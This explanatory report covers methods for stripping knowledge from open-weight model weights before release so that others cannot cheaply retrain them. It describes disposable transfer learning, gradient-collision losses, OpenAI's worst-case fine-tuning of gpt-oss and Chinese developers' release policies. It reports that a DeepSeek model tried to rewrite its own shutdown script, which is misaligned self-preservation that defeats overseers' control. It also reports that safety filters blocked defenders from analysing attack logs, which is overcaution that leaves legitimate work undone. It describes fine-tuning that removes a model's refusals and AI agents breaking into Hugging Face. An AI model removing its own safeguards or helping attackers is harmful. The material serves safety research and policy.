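# Removing knowledge from model weights before release to resist unauthorised adaptation

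## What is released with a model's weights, and what could be taken out first?

Several techniques remove knowledge from an AI model's weights before its developer releases it. They change the model so that the published copy still does its intended job, but anyone who retrains it for a different job gets little help from what the model learned earlier. The techniques are for open-weight models, which *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (Tse, Galeev and colleagues, 2026) defines as models whose parameters anyone can download, usually without the training data.

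Suppose a company owns a huge private collection of labelled photographs. Google has one called JFT-300M, which *Disposable Transfer Learning for Selective Source Task Unlearning* (Koh, Shon and colleagues) mentions as a dataset only its owner can use. The company trains an image classifier on its collection, then trains it a little more on a few hundred pictures of diseased leaves until it can name the disease, and puts the model file online. Farmers can use it to identify diseases, but a competitor who downloads the same file also gets much of what the network learned from the private photographs, and can build on it.

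### How a classifier learns, and why others can reuse it

An image classifier uses a long chain of simple arithmetic to turn the pixel values of a picture into a list of probabilities, one for each label. The released file holds the model's weights, or parameters, which are the millions or billions of numbers that this arithmetic uses along the way. Two networks with the same layout but different weights give different answers to the same picture.

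Training usually starts from random weights. A loss function puts a number on how wrong each answer is. Classifiers mostly use the cross-entropy loss, which is minus the logarithm of the probability the model gave to the correct label, so a confident right answer costs almost nothing and a confident wrong one costs a lot. The gradient of the loss is a list with one entry per weight, and each entry is the rate at which the loss would rise if that weight went up slightly. A training step moves every weight a short distance the other way:

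new weights = old weights − η × gradient

Here η, the learning rate, sets the length of the step. Koh and colleagues use a standard approximation to show how a step on one photograph affects another. After a step on photograph m, the loss on photograph n changes by about

−η × (gradient for m · gradient for n)

where the dot means multiplying the two lists entry by entry and adding up the results. If the two gradients point in similar directions, the sum is positive and the loss on n falls, even though the model took no step on n.

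Training on the private collection is called pretraining, the extra training on leaves is called fine-tuning, and the two stages together are called transfer learning. Transfer learning is useful because fine-tuning needs so little data. In one of Koh and colleagues' experiments, the "private" set was CIFAR-100, a collection of small photographs in a hundred categories, and the small task used 1% of the training images from CIFAR-10, which has ten categories. A network trained only on those CIFAR-10 images reached 35.12% accuracy, while one pretrained on CIFAR-100 first reached 70.93%.

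Koh and colleagues then took the finished model, already adapted to its small task, and fine-tuned it again on a tenth of the training images of a third dataset, STL-10. They call this piggyback learning. The model reached 65.25%, against 39.58% for a network trained from scratch on the same amount of data. The owner of the original pretrained model, adapting it directly to STL-10, got 63.45%. This result worries the company because the piggybacker lost nothing by starting from the published version. Fine-tuning on a small dataset barely changes the weights, so what the model learned in pretraining is still there.

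Those products are mostly features, the useful measurements that a network's early and middle layers extract from a picture. Only the last layer turns them into labels. The textbook *Deep Learning for Physicists* (2026) gives the example of a network trained to recognise handwritten English letters, whose features have a good chance of working for German or Spanish too and may work to some extent for other scripts. Mohamud and Brink (2025), in *An empirical study of task and feature correlations*, find that when part of a network is reused for a new task, accuracy rises steadily with the correlation between the new task and the original one. When the correlation is low, reusing only the lower layers works better. For medical images, *Benchmarking transferability of SSL pretraining to same and different modality segmentation tasks* (2026) reports that fine-tuning on CT scans changed the low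 and middle layers little and the highest layers a lot, but fine-tuning on MR scans changed every layer.

*DINOv3* (2025) describes its image model's features as free of bias toward any one task. *UltraBench 2* (2026), which tests such models on ultrasound scans, reports that the model was pretrained on 1.689 billion images from public Instagram posts. Few people adapting the model could assemble a dataset like that themselves, which is why the weights are valuable to them.

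### Why protection has to sit in the weights

A company that keeps its model on its own servers and sells access can also control its use by filtering inputs and outputs, watching for misuse and closing accounts. Once it publishes the weights, users can avoid all of these controls. Henderson, Mitchell and colleagues (2022), in *Self-Destructing Models*, give the example of Stable Diffusion, an image generator released with a filter to blank out offensive pictures. The filter was a separate piece of code, so users could delete it. The company also can't monitor how people use the model when it runs on their own computers.

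The developer also cannot withdraw a model once its weights are published. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O'Brien and colleagues, 2026) compares two OpenAI releases. OpenAI went back to an earlier version of GPT-4o after outside testers found that an April 2025 update flattered users excessively and encouraged self-harm. It cannot do this with gpt-oss-120b, because it published the weights and nobody can recall the copies. Any lasting protection therefore has to be in the weights themselves.

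### Two meanings of unlearning

The obvious candidate for removing knowledge from a model is machine unlearning, a term that Cao and Yang coined in 2015. Much of the early work responded to European data protection law, which lets a person demand the deletion of personal data that a model may already have trained on. The training data to be removed is called the forget set, and the rest is the retain set. Under the standard definition, unlearning succeeds if the altered model is statistically indistinguishable from one trained from scratch on the retain set alone. Retraining from scratch would meet this definition perfectly but takes too much compute, so researchers look for approximations that need less.

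Triantafillou, Humayun and colleagues (2026), in *We Should Distinguish Unlearning From Untraining*, argue that the word "unlearning" covers two problems. They call undoing the effect of particular examples "untraining". They would reserve "unlearning" for removing a whole concept or behaviour, of which the forget set is only a sample. Suppose the forget set contains two pictures of circles and the training set has many others. A model retrained without those two will still recognise circles, including the two it never saw, so perfect untraining changes almost nothing. Perfect unlearning of circles means matching a model that never trained on any circle.

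Our company's problem fits neither description well. The company wants to remove general visual skill, and Triantafillou and colleagues say explicitly that a capability like edge detection may have no natural forget set, since a model can learn it from almost any picture. The company's goal also conflicts with the retraining standard, which *Position: The Term "Machine Unlearning" Is Overused in LLMs* (2026) insists on. Under that standard, if the forget set contributed to a skill, true unlearning removes that skill too, and a method designed to keep it is suppression or editing. In the CIFAR experiment, a model that had never seen the pretraining images would score about 35% on the small task, but the developer wants to publish the model that scores about 71% and only stop others from getting the same boost. That isn't unlearning by the strict definition, although much of the literature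 calls it that.

### Bad answers, absent knowledge and slow relearning

A developer who has tried to remove knowledge from a model will naturally test the model on it. A low score shows that the model now answers badly, but the knowledge may still be in the weights, and even if it has gone, the model may be able to learn it again easily.

Koh and colleagues show that a model's accuracy at release can be a poor guide to how much accuracy retraining will restore. One removal method raised the loss on the pretraining images, and accuracy on those hundred categories fell from 67.46% to 0.02%. After retraining on a tenth of the same images, accuracy rose to 60.92%, not far below the 68.10% of a model from which nothing had been removed. Another method left accuracy at 2.41% at release, but the same retraining raised it only to 43.57%. A developer choosing between the two by accuracy at release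 would have picked the method that resisted retraining less. Koh and colleagues' explanation is that a method can wreck the last layer, which turns features into labels, and leave the features intact.

The 0.02% accuracy is suspiciously low. Blind guessing among a hundred equally common categories would get 1%, and a model can't do worse than that unless its answers still depend on the right ones. Henderson and colleagues guard against the same problem in tasks with two labels, where a model trained to give wrong answers may just swap the labels, which anyone could then swap back.

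Absence is a much stricter condition. *Removing Information Content Does Not Certify Tamper Resistance in Open-Weight Models* (Rosati, Carbo and colleagues, 2026) defines it as statistical independence between the model's internal representation of an input and the correct label, so that no method of reading the representation beats guessing from how common each label is. The paper proves that even this does not guarantee resistance to adaptation, using a model with a single weight, a. The input x is either −1 or +1, the correct answer is x, and the model's output is a × x. If the model is released with a = 0, its output is always zero and carries no information about the answer. But the squared-error loss is ½(a − 1)², and its gradient at a = 0 is −1, so one training step with learning rate 1 sets a to 1 and the model answers every input correctly.

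Rosati and colleagues measure real networks by counting the training steps needed to reach a chosen loss or accuracy. They did this for several versions of BERT-Tiny, a very small language model, on a task where random guessing is right 50% of the time.

| Version of the model | Accuracy at release | Steps to recover |
|---|---|---|
| Pretrained, never trained on the task | about 50% | about 75 |
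| Trained on the task, then scrubbed | 53.4% | about 252 |
| Random weights | 50.0% | more than 1,000 |

The three versions perform similarly when tested at release. The one that had never trained on the task learned it fastest, because its general pretraining was undamaged. These results are averages over three runs on a tiny model, and the never-trained version was also worse at the task the developer wanted to keep, so the exact ratios don't mean much, though the ordering is harder to dismiss. The same work shows that some changes to the weights alter the number of steps needed to relearn the task without changing any output, so slow relearning doesn't prove that any knowledge has been removed.

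Larger language models behave in a similar way. In *Preemptive LLM Unlearning Against Forbidden Capability Acquisition via Gradient Sealing*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2026) began with a two-billion-parameter model that they had not trained on any facts about twenty invented authors. They used existing unlearning methods to lower its score on those authors further, then fine-tuned it on other facts about the same people. The model still learned the facts. On a measure of how readily it reproduces the right answer, one treated version rose from 0.032 to 0.257 and another from 0.112 to 0.326.

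### Who the adapter is, and the most that removal can do

The usual threat model, meaning the assumptions about what the adapter has and wants, is that the adapter has the complete weights, some data for the new task and a limited budget. In a 2024 paper on *SOPHON*, a defence for pretrained models, Deng, Pang and colleagues add that the adapter may know about the protection and choose any fine-tuning method. The adapter also wants a model that works. Li and colleagues count an attempt as successful only if the forbidden skill rises above one threshold while ordinary performance stays above another. They reason that if ordinary performance collapses, the new skill may come mainly from the adapter's own data rather than from the released weights.

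In *Limits of Convergence-Rate Control for Open-Weight Safety*, Rosati, Zeng and colleagues (2026) exclude from consideration anyone who can afford to train a model from scratch or to distil one, which means training a new model to imitate an existing model's outputs. They also distinguish accidental misuse, which a modest obstacle may be enough to prevent, from misuse by motivated attackers, whose skill and money vary.

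"Limited budget" is the vaguest term here. Casper and colleagues warn that even thousands of steps of fine-tuning may take only minutes and cost tens of dollars, and they don't know whether having to find training data would slow people down much. Tse and colleagues stress that the largest open-weight models still take substantial compute and expertise to fine-tune. Both can be right, since each step costs more on a larger model. A developer therefore learns little from a step count until someone converts it into money and time for the model in question.

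There is also a limit on what removal could achieve even if it worked perfectly. As Deng and colleagues observe, an adapter who finds the protected weights worse than useless can throw them away and start from random ones. That is the from-scratch ceiling: at best, the released weights are no more help than a fresh network. Henderson and colleagues put it as a difference, for an adapter with n examples:

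advantage(n) = best score starting from the released weights − best score starting from random weights

Both scores are the best the adapter can find within the same limit on attempts. With perfect protection, the advantage is zero or less. A parallel definition fixes the score and compares the computation needed to reach it.

Removing knowledge from the weights can achieve very little if the new task is easy to learn without them. When Henderson and colleagues tried to block a model from inferring gender from short biographies, they found that a randomly initialised network learned the task to over 90% accuracy from ten examples. They had to replace the pronouns to make the task hard enough to study. Removal also makes less difference when data is plentiful. As Koh and colleagues gave the piggybacker more of the training set, the differences between protected and unprotected models shrank.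 Some help also remains however the weights are changed. Mohamud and Brink found that even with provably unrelated tasks, Bob did significantly better than chance because of Alice's choice of network design and optimiser (the rule for updating the weights). Removal therefore has most to offer where the new task is hard, data is scarce and pretraining was expensive, which describes the leaf classifier's competitor fairly well.

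### "Source" and "target"

Papers on disposable transfer learning and non-transferable learning use "source" and "target" in opposite ways. In disposable transfer learning, Koh and colleagues' name for discarding pretraining knowledge after adaptation, the developer wants to erase the source task and keep the target task. Non-transferable learning tries to stop a model from working in a chosen domain. *Toward Robust Non-Transferable Learning* (Hong, Xiang and Liu, 2025) describes how the developer preserves performance on the source domain and degrades it on the target domain, so a fall in source accuracy is a failure rather than a success, as it would be in disposable transfer learning.

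This report uses three terms. The intended task is what the released model should still do well, such as naming leaf diseases. Source knowledge, using "source" as Koh and colleagues do, is whatever the model learned in pretraining that the intended task does not need and that others could reuse. A restricted domain is a specified task or subject on which the developer wants the model to keep performing poorly, even after fine-tuning.

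## Why would a developer remove knowledge before release, and do developers do it?

Developers have two reasons to make published weights hard to adapt. The first is to protect their property by stopping others from profiting from their expensive private data and training. The second is to prevent misuse by stopping people from retraining the model to help with biological, chemical or cyber attacks. By late 2026, several large Chinese developers had said they removed hacking ability from their newest models to prevent misuse. The property motive appears mainly in academic papers.

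### The property motive

The company with the leaf-disease classifier wants to stop its competitor from building on the published file. Koh and colleagues treat a pretrained model's general performance as its owner's private property, and they designed disposable transfer learning to keep it exclusive to the owner.

The company doesn't know whether the competitor will build a classifier for birds, car parts or something else, so it can't list the subjects to remove. It has to make the model harder to adapt to other tasks in general, keeping only what the leaf task needs. This is at least conceivable when the intended task is so narrow.

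The competitor will also give up if repairing the company's weights costs more than collecting its own photographs, buying a licence or starting from a published general-purpose image model such as DINOv3. The protection can therefore work even if a specialist with time to spare could still recover the features. The company can also sue a firm that sells a product in breach of its licence.

### The misuse motive

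A developer worried about misuse can usually name the specific danger. For example, OpenAI rates a model's biological risk as "High" if the model gives novices meaningful help in creating known biological threats, as Wallace, Watkins and colleagues explain in *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (2025). The developer wants the model to stay weak in that domain and easy to adapt everywhere else. A general language model is meant to be used for thousands of tasks, many of which the developer has never thought of, so making it hard to adapt to any task would defeat the purpose of publishing it.

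The protection also has to be much stronger, because one person who restores a dangerous capability can publish the result, and then nobody else has to repeat the work. This already happens with models trained to refuse harmful requests. Wallace and colleagues note that "uncensored" versions of many open models are publicly available. A method that stops 99 out of 100 people who try to adapt the model might be enough for the leaf company, but probably not for a developer worried about pathogens.

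### OpenAI's worst-case test of gpt-oss

Before OpenAI released its gpt-oss models in August 2025, Wallace and colleagues at the company tested how dangerous others could make the larger one. For earlier releases, developers had mostly reported how often a model refused unsafe requests, which reveals little about its behaviour after someone retrains it. The researchers therefore took the role of an attacker, which they assumed to be a skilled team with a computing budget in the millions of dollars, able to gather specialist data but unable to build a comparable model from scratch.

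They used reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for answers that score well. They first rewarded the model for complying with unsafe requests, and its refusal rate fell to nearly zero while it kept its general abilities. They then trained it further in biology, where it could use a web browser, and separately in cybersecurity.

The biology training had a large effect on some tests. On one set of long-answer questions about biological threats, the released model scored zero because it refused to answer, while the retrained version beat the human expert baseline of about 20%. The retrained version still fell short of experts at finding errors in laboratory protocols. Wallace and colleagues attribute most of the improvement to the model no longer refusing and having a browser, so fine-tuning mainly exposed ability the model already had.

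For cybersecurity, they trained the model on 264 hacking puzzles of the kind used in competitions. Its score on harder, professional puzzles rose by less than the margin of error, and it completed no attack on simulated computer networks without hints. Most of its failures came from general weaknesses in managing time, using tools and persisting with promising approaches. An attack needs both hacking knowledge and general competence, and removing knowledge affects only the first. If a model is limited by its general competence, its successor may be more dangerous without having learned anything new about hacking.

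OpenAI then compared the retrained model with others. It scored lower than o3, a closed OpenAI model that the company had rated below its "High" level, on every internal biology test but one, where it led by one point. On outside tests run with the non-profit SecureBio, it roughly matched o3 and scored 3 to 5 points higher than DeepSeek's R1 with browsing. On most of the biology tests, at least one other open-weight model already came close to the released version of gpt-oss. Wallace and colleagues concluded that publishing gpt-oss would add little to what was already available, and this contributed to the decision to release it.

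The test had two weaknesses that would bias its estimate of risk in opposite directions. The researchers didn't retrain the rival models in the same way, so they probably understated what those models could do and overstated the extra risk from gpt-oss. But their training data was fairly small, and they didn't try training gpt-oss on the hazardous documents that OpenAI had filtered out of its pretraining data, so a better-prepared attacker might have got further.

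They also warn that if each developer releases a model because it is only slightly more capable than the last, small steps can add up to a dangerous level of capability without any single release looking reckless. They expect that continuing to release models safely will require new methods, including ways to stop users from tuning a model for certain tasks.

### Thinking Machines and DeepSeek

A year later the American company Thinking Machines took a similar approach to its open-weight models Inkling and Inkling-Small. Its *A Safe Path to Open Weights* (31 July 2026) describes the company's own safety tests, tests by four outside organisations and a fine-tuning study meant to draw out the worst the models could do. The company concluded that releasing Inkling was unlikely to add material risk beyond that of existing open models.

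Thinking Machines would like to separate dangerous capabilities from general intelligence. It is particularly interested in capabilities that depend on specialised knowledge, which developers might reduce by choosing the pretraining data or training the model further. But it calls this "an active research question rather than an established solution". For now it favours staged releases, in which a developer might first offer monitored access or run fine-tuning on its own servers, and publish the weights only when the evidence supports it.

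DeepSeek, one of the main Chinese developers of open-weight models, set out more formal rules on 3 December 2026. Its policy covers cyberattacks, chemical and biological risks, harmful manipulation and loss of human control. According to TechNode's *DeepSeek sets safety conditions for releasing its most capable model weights* (2026), the company assigns a separate tier for each area.

| Tier | The model's ability in one risk area | What publishing the weights requires |
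|---|---|---|
| L1 | Below the strongest existing open-weight model | The usual safety evaluation |
| L2 | At least equal to the strongest open-weight model, but below the leading models | Further risk analysis, mitigation and approval |
| L3 | At least equal to the leading models | A documented safety margin below the company's red lines |

DeepSeek's internal ethics committee must approve the release of weights at L2 and above, according to 刘 (2026), in *DeepSeek发布AI风险管理政策，最强模型开源将面临更严审核*. If the remaining risk is unacceptable, DeepSeek can pause the release, switch to a different version of the model or remove the dangerous capability, according to another Chinese news report, 凤凰网's *DeepSeek披露AI系统性风险管理政策，设模型开源红线* (2026). The policy therefore allows removal but does not commit DeepSeek to it.

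The policy also requires DeepSeek to test each model without service-level guardrails, the filters that a company runs on its own servers, before publishing it. ChinaTechNews' *DeepSeek Isn't Ditching Open-Source AI* (2026) reports that, in an outside evaluation by Concordia AI, a DeepSeek model tried to rewrite its own shutdown script 40% of the time without the provider's guardrails and 12% of the time with them.

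This kind of test measures what a model can do as released, whereas OpenAI and Thinking Machines also tried to measure what a model could do after fine-tuning. Under a tier system, a model that reaches L3 only for cyberattacks could drop a tier if its developer removed its hacking ability. But if the developer tested only the released model, it could get the same result by suppressing the ability, even if a little fine-tuning would restore it. The boundary of L1 also rises whenever anyone publishes a stronger open-weight model, which is the gradual escalation that OpenAI's researchers warned about.

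The status of the policy is uncertain. On 4 December, the Chinese news site Guancha (观察者网) reported in *DeepSeek首次写明什么情况不开源* (2026) that the document had disappeared from DeepSeek's website, and relied on copies that users had saved. On 5 December, ChinaTechNews still described the rules as DeepSeek's new policy. DeepSeek may have withdrawn the document to revise it or for a more mundane reason, so for now its rules are best treated as a statement of intent.

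### Companies that say they have removed hacking ability

Moonshot AI, another Chinese developer, went beyond testing in October 2026. According to AsiaOne's *Moonshot curbs hacking ability in new Kimi model* (2026), the company said it had reduced the offensive cyber capabilities of Kimi K3.1 Pro, whose weights it planned to publish. *Kimi K3.1 Pro* (Maier, 2026) describes how the company measured the model's ability to write working exploits, which are programs that take advantage of a software flaw, and then deliberately reduced it.

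Tencent followed on 4 November with Hy4. Reuters' *Tencent rolls out AI model trained with limited cybersecurity data* (2026) quotes the company as saying it limited the model's cybersecurity training data to "defensive" content. According to InternetUA's *Китайські техногіганти «роззброюють» ШІ* (2026), Tencent left out material on building hacking tools and breaking into other people's systems, but trained the model to find software vulnerabilities and help fix them. Its security staff found no sign that Hy4 increased the risk of hacking. Tencent promised to publish the weights later, with a safety report.

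Attack and defence seem hard to separate here. Tencent has kept the ability to find vulnerabilities, which attackers also need to break into a program.

Alibaba announced its flagship Qwen4-Max on 16 November. EFE (2026) reports that the company removed training data to limit the model's use in cyberattacks while preserving its defensive functions. But Stan (2026) reports in *Alibaba launches Qwen4-Max without open weights* that Alibaba kept the weights closed, unlike those of earlier flagships. So removing dangerous material doesn't always lead to an open release, and a company can have commercial reasons to keep its best model closed.

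### What removal from one model can achieve

All these companies publish into a world that already has other open-weight models, and this limits what any one of them can prevent. The from-scratch ceiling assumes that an adapter who gives up on the protected weights has to start from random ones. In practice the adapter can download a rival's model. Suppose each model gets a score for some dangerous skill after the adapter has done their best with it. Then

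capability prevented = unprotected score − the higher of (protected score, best alternative's score)

If the unprotected model would reach 60, the protected one reaches 20 and the best alternative reaches 50, removal prevents only 10 points of capability, and it prevents nothing if the alternative also reaches 60. The same limit applies to the property motive, because the leaf company can only keep a competitor from an advantage that published image models don't already provide.

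For an attacker, the main alternative to Moonshot's K3.1 Pro is the company's earlier model, Kimi K3. Other products were already using K3 as a base before Moonshot removed knowledge from K3.1 Pro. According to The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin*, British and American government testers found that K3 was better at offensive cyber tasks than GLM-5.2, the previous open-weight leader, and that K3's safeguards did not stop it from helping to develop exploits. Even if the removal from K3.1 Pro were perfect, an attacker could still use K3, so removal withholds at most the improvement between the two versions.

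Removing knowledge has more effect in the leading open model, because the alternatives are weaker. How long this lasts depends on how quickly other developers catch up and what they publish. In *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) measured how far open models trail closed ones on cyber tasks. On 70 short tasks, GLM-5.2, an open model released in June 2026, did about as well as the best closed models from four months earlier. In a longer simulated attack on a company network, it got as far as a closed model released nearly seven months earlier. Through most of 2025, the gap had been six to ten months. AISI regards the simulated attack as weaker evidence than the short tasks, and it doesn't assume that open models will repeat the large jump that closed models made in April 2026.

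AISI treats this gap as time for defenders to use the strongest closed models to fix their systems before similar abilities become available without safeguards. Removing knowledge from the leading open model could extend that time, but only until another developer publishes an equally capable model without removing the same knowledge. If one company acts alone, the extra time might be a matter of months.

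### The argument over restricting adaptation

Supporters of removal see it as a way to keep publishing weights. Hedlin (2026), in *US Leadership on Open-Weight Models is Key to Global AI Safety*, argues that a US ban on open-weight models would leave the field to Chinese models, some of them more dangerous. He wants the US to develop methods for removing dangerous capabilities and share them with China, as it once shared nuclear safety technology with the Soviet Union. The Chinese government encourages open models but gives equal weight to security and control, and Webster (2026), in *Will China Crack Down on Open-Weight Models?*, thinks it has not yet decided how to combine these aims. Removing one domain of knowledge makes a model more available to people who don't need that domain if the developer would realistically have kept the weights private otherwise, but users lose that knowledge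 and gain nothing if the developer would have published the full model anyway.

Opponents reply that the purpose of publishing weights is to let people adapt them. Thinking Machines wants to reduce dangerous capabilities, but argues that people doing a job know best what AI should do there and should be able to shape their models directly. The American company Harvey, for instance, built a legal model called Tenet on Kimi K3, according to Xinhua's *AI '통제 이탈' 논란 속...中 오픈웨이트 모델 존재감 부상* (2026). This objection is much stronger against protecting property than against preventing misuse. Harvey could not have used a model that resisted all retraining, but one without knowledge of pathogens would probably have served it just as well.

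Restriction can also hurt defenders. In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing models. Yao Shunyu, Tencent's chief AI scientist, says that safety filters stopped closed American models such as Anthropic's Claude from analysing the attack commands, so Hugging Face used the open Chinese model GLM-5.2 to interpret its logs. Techkoll's *Tencent och Moonshot AI begränsar hackningsförmågan i öppna AI-modeller* (2026) gives this account, but Xinhua reports that OpenAI carried out the analysis. *How a Chinese model stopped a cyberattack when US guard rails failed* (Wei, 2026) concludes from the incident that closed models aren't inherently safer.

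Yao's example is about refusals, but missing knowledge could be worse for a defender. A provider can lift a filter for a hospital or bank it has vetted, but if the model never learned how an attack works, the defender has to train it or find another one. The example is therefore somewhat at odds with Tencent's decision to leave offensive material out of Hy4. Yao favours a mixture of open and closed models, and thinks that attack and defence are even harder to separate in biology than in cybersecurity.

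Safety researchers have a similar complaint because, as AISI points out, some of their work requires access to the weights. Weights that resist fine-tuning would also make a worst-case study like OpenAI's harder for outsiders to repeat. If the dangerous skill did not return, they would not know whether it was gone or they had stopped fine-tuning too soon.

The last objection is that safety can become an excuse for commercial lock-in. DeepSeek's policy lists less dependence on a single provider among the benefits of open weights, according to 观察者网, and AISI values them as a base that the provider can't change or withdraw. A developer that makes its weights hard to adapt regains some of that control, because a customer who needs a new task has to pay the developer for it. This is the intended result under the property motive but should be a small side effect under the misuse motive, so the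 breadth of a restriction is a fair test of the stated reason. A company that blocks only help with pathogens gives up little business and gains little power over its customers, but one that cites pathogens while blocking all retraining is also protecting its market.

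## How can a source task be erased while the intended task is kept?

The leaf company wants a model that still names leaf diseases but is a poor starting point for other tasks. Koh and colleagues proposed a method for this, disposable transfer learning, at ICCV 2023. It adds a third stage to pretraining and fine-tuning. The company pretrains a network on its private photographs, fine-tunes it on leaves, and then trains it again to remove what it learned from the private photographs. It publishes only the final weights.

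Because the company does the erasing, it can still train on the private photographs at that point. Its problem is otherwise harder than ordinary unlearning. Most unlearning methods remove what a network learned from a small part of one dataset and keep the rest, whereas the company wants to remove what the network learned from nearly all its training data and keep a skill learned from a different, far smaller dataset.

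### The disposal stage

During disposal, the company trains the network on a weighted sum of two losses:

total loss = (1 − λ) × retaining loss + λ × unlearning loss

The number λ, between 0 and 1, sets the balance. At λ = 0 the stage only preserves the intended task, and at λ = 1 it only attacks the source knowledge. According to the supplement to *Disposable Transfer Learning for Source Task Unlearning* (2023), the main experiment used λ = 0.3, and the network has one body of shared features with a separate final layer for each task. In the company's case, one final layer identifies leaf diseases and the other identifies the categories of the private collection.

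The retaining loss uses distillation. The company keeps a frozen copy of the adapted model as a "teacher". The network in training, the "student", starts out identical to it. Both process the same photograph, and the loss measures how far apart their answers are:

retaining loss = average over photographs of Σ p × log(p / q)

Here p is the teacher's probability for a label, q is the student's, and Σ sums the terms over all labels. The sum, called the Kullback–Leibler divergence, is zero when p and q are equal for every label.

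Koh and colleagues compute this loss on the private photographs rather than on the leaf pictures. Given a photograph of a bicycle, the teacher still has to divide its probabilities among the leaf diagnoses, perhaps 70% rust, 25% blight and 5% healthy. These numbers are meaningless as a diagnosis, but they depend on the features that the leaf layer uses, so a student that reproduces them for thousands of varied photographs must have preserved those features. A few hundred leaf pictures are a much weaker check, because the student could match the teacher on all of them and still differ from it on new leaves. In the main experiment, the intended task had 500 training pictures and the source task had 50,000.

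Koh and colleagues compared this with three other ways of retaining the intended task: distillation on the intended task's own pictures, training on those pictures with their correct labels, and a continual-learning technique that corrects any update that would raise the loss on the intended task. Both forms of distillation kept more accuracy on the intended task than the other two methods for the same degree of protection.

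### Making the gradients collide

The unlearning loss is the new part of the method. It uses the earlier approximation that a training step on photograph m changes the loss on photograph n by about −η × (g_m · g_n), where g_m and g_n are the gradients of the loss on m and n. This comes from the first term of a Taylor expansion. The step moves the weights by −η × g_m, and for a small step the loss on n changes by roughly the dot product of g_n and that movement.

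Suppose the network has only two weights and η is 0.1. If the gradients for the two photographs are (3, 1) and (2, −1), their inner product is 3 × 2 + 1 × (−1) = 5, so a step on the first photograph lowers the loss on the second by about 0.5, even though the network did not train on the second. If the second gradient is (−1, 2) instead, the inner product is −3 + 2 = −1, and the same step raises the loss on the second photograph by about 0.1.

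Ordinary training works because most steps are of the first kind. Koh and colleagues' gradient collision loss is the average inner product over all pairs of source photographs, and disposal pushes it down:

gradient collision loss = average of g_m · g_n over all pairs with m ≠ n

The aim is a network for which learning one source photograph doesn't help with the others, or even makes performance on them worse. With many photographs, the realistic goal is for learning one to have no effect on the others, because their gradients can't all point in opposite directions. For a thousand gradients of length 1, the average inner product over pairs can't fall below about −0.001. Koh and colleagues accordingly describe the gradients as converging towards right angles.

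Fifty thousand photographs make about 1.25 billion pairs, far too many to compute at every step. Koh and colleagues instead take a small random batch, split it into chunks and average the gradient within each chunk. They used four chunks, which make six pairs.

To lower this loss, the company needs its gradient. Because the loss is itself made of gradients, that means second derivatives. The full table of second derivatives, called the Hessian, has one entry for every pair of weights. The network in these experiments, ResNet-18, has about 11 million weights, so its Hessian would have more than 100 trillion entries. Fortunately the calculation needs only the Hessian multiplied by a particular vector, and software can get that product from a second backward pass through the network without ever writing out the table. With H_m for the Hessian of chunk m, and four chunks,

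gradient of the collision loss = 1/6 × Σ H_m × (sum of the other three chunks' gradients)

The saving comes from adding up the other chunks' gradients before multiplying. Working pair by pair would take two products for each of the six pairs, or twelve in all, while the grouped form takes four. With 32 chunks the comparison would be 992 against 32. The cost therefore grows in proportion to the number of chunks, where the naive version grows with its square, and each chunk can run on its own processor. What remains is the second backward pass, which Koh and colleagues say takes about as much time and memory as an ordinary one. (Gradient sealing, the later method from Li and colleagues, also acts on gradients but avoids second derivatives.)

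The whole stage is still expensive. According to the supplement, disposal ran for 90 passes over the source dataset, the same number as pretraining, and each pass took more computation. Disposal would probably more than double the training bill for a company with hundreds of millions of photographs.

An inner product can be small because two gradients are nearly at right angles or because they are short. The supplement tests a version of the loss that counts only the angle, and it did worse than every other unlearning loss in the comparison. Much of the protection therefore seems to depend on making the gradients shorter. The pseudocode printed in the main paper also penalises length directly, which the formula does not, because it multiplies each chunk's gradient by the sum over all the chunks, including its own. Anyone repeating the work would have to choose between the pseudocode and the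 formula.

### Why a low score on the source task misleads

Koh and colleagues compared gradient collision with three simpler unlearning losses, keeping the same retaining loss throughout:

- Random labels: train on the source photographs with randomly chosen labels, so that the network memorises wrong answers.
- Uniform outputs: train the network to give every source category the same probability, which is 1% each when there are a hundred.
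- Gradient ascent: run ordinary training backwards, so that each step raises the cross-entropy loss on the source photographs. Researchers later used the same idea on language models.

They measure protection by piggyback learning accuracy, which is the test accuracy a released model reaches after piggyback learning on a small training set with a fixed recipe. Lower accuracy means better protection. The piggybacker's task can also be the source task, in which case the metric measures how much of the original skill a little retraining restores.

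Accuracy at release was a poor guide to recovery in the earlier comparison of gradient ascent and gradient collision. The uniform-output model is a closer match for gradient collision, since the two scored 2.74% and 2.41% on the hundred source categories at release. After retraining on a tenth of the source data, the uniform-output model reached 55.06% and the gradient-collision model only 43.57%. The supplement reports a rank correlation of −0.505 between source accuracy and piggyback accuracy across many models with different losses and values of λ, meaning that models that scored worse on the source task at release tended to recover more of it.

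Koh and colleagues blame last-layer collapse, in which the final layer stops working but the features stay intact. The published model never uses the layer that classifies the private categories, so disposal can ruin that layer without raising the retaining loss. Gradient ascent makes this especially easy because the cross-entropy loss grows without limit as the probability of the correct label approaches zero, and changing a few weights near the output is enough to push the probability that low.

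If the last layer is the weak point, the developer could try freezing it to force the damage into earlier layers. The supplement reports this test for all three baselines, which behaved much as before. Koh and colleagues infer that the damage moved to the topmost unfrozen layers.

Other researchers have since found the same false success in ordinary unlearning, which aims to remove some categories and keep the rest. *An Illusion of Unlearning?* (2026) compares updating a whole network with updating only its last layer. With one common method, the full update left 92.85% accuracy on the categories to keep and 0% on those to forget. The last-layer update left 93.08% and 0%, even though it did not change the features computed by the earlier layers.

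Kim, Cha and Kim (2025), in *Are We Truly Forgetting?*, looked for the problem on a larger scale by removing 100 of the thousand categories in ImageNet, a collection of about 1.28 million photographs. They measured how similarly two networks arrange the same pictures internally. A network that has truly unlearned the 100 categories should resemble one trained without them. Every method they tested left the network closer to the original than to the retrained one, though a few, including gradient ascent and random labels, damaged its features so badly overall that it resembled neither.

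In that test, even a perfectly retrained network would have much in common with the original, because it would learn most of the same features from the remaining 900 categories. Kim and colleagues therefore propose a harder version, in which the categories to remove are similar to those of a later task, such as identifying bird species. Disposable transfer learning is harder still, because the developer wants to remove the features themselves. One response is to apply the unlearning loss at several depths of the network, as *Erase at the Core* (2026) does. Gradient collision also reaches the deeper layers, because it acts on the gradients of all the weights.

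### What the experiments found

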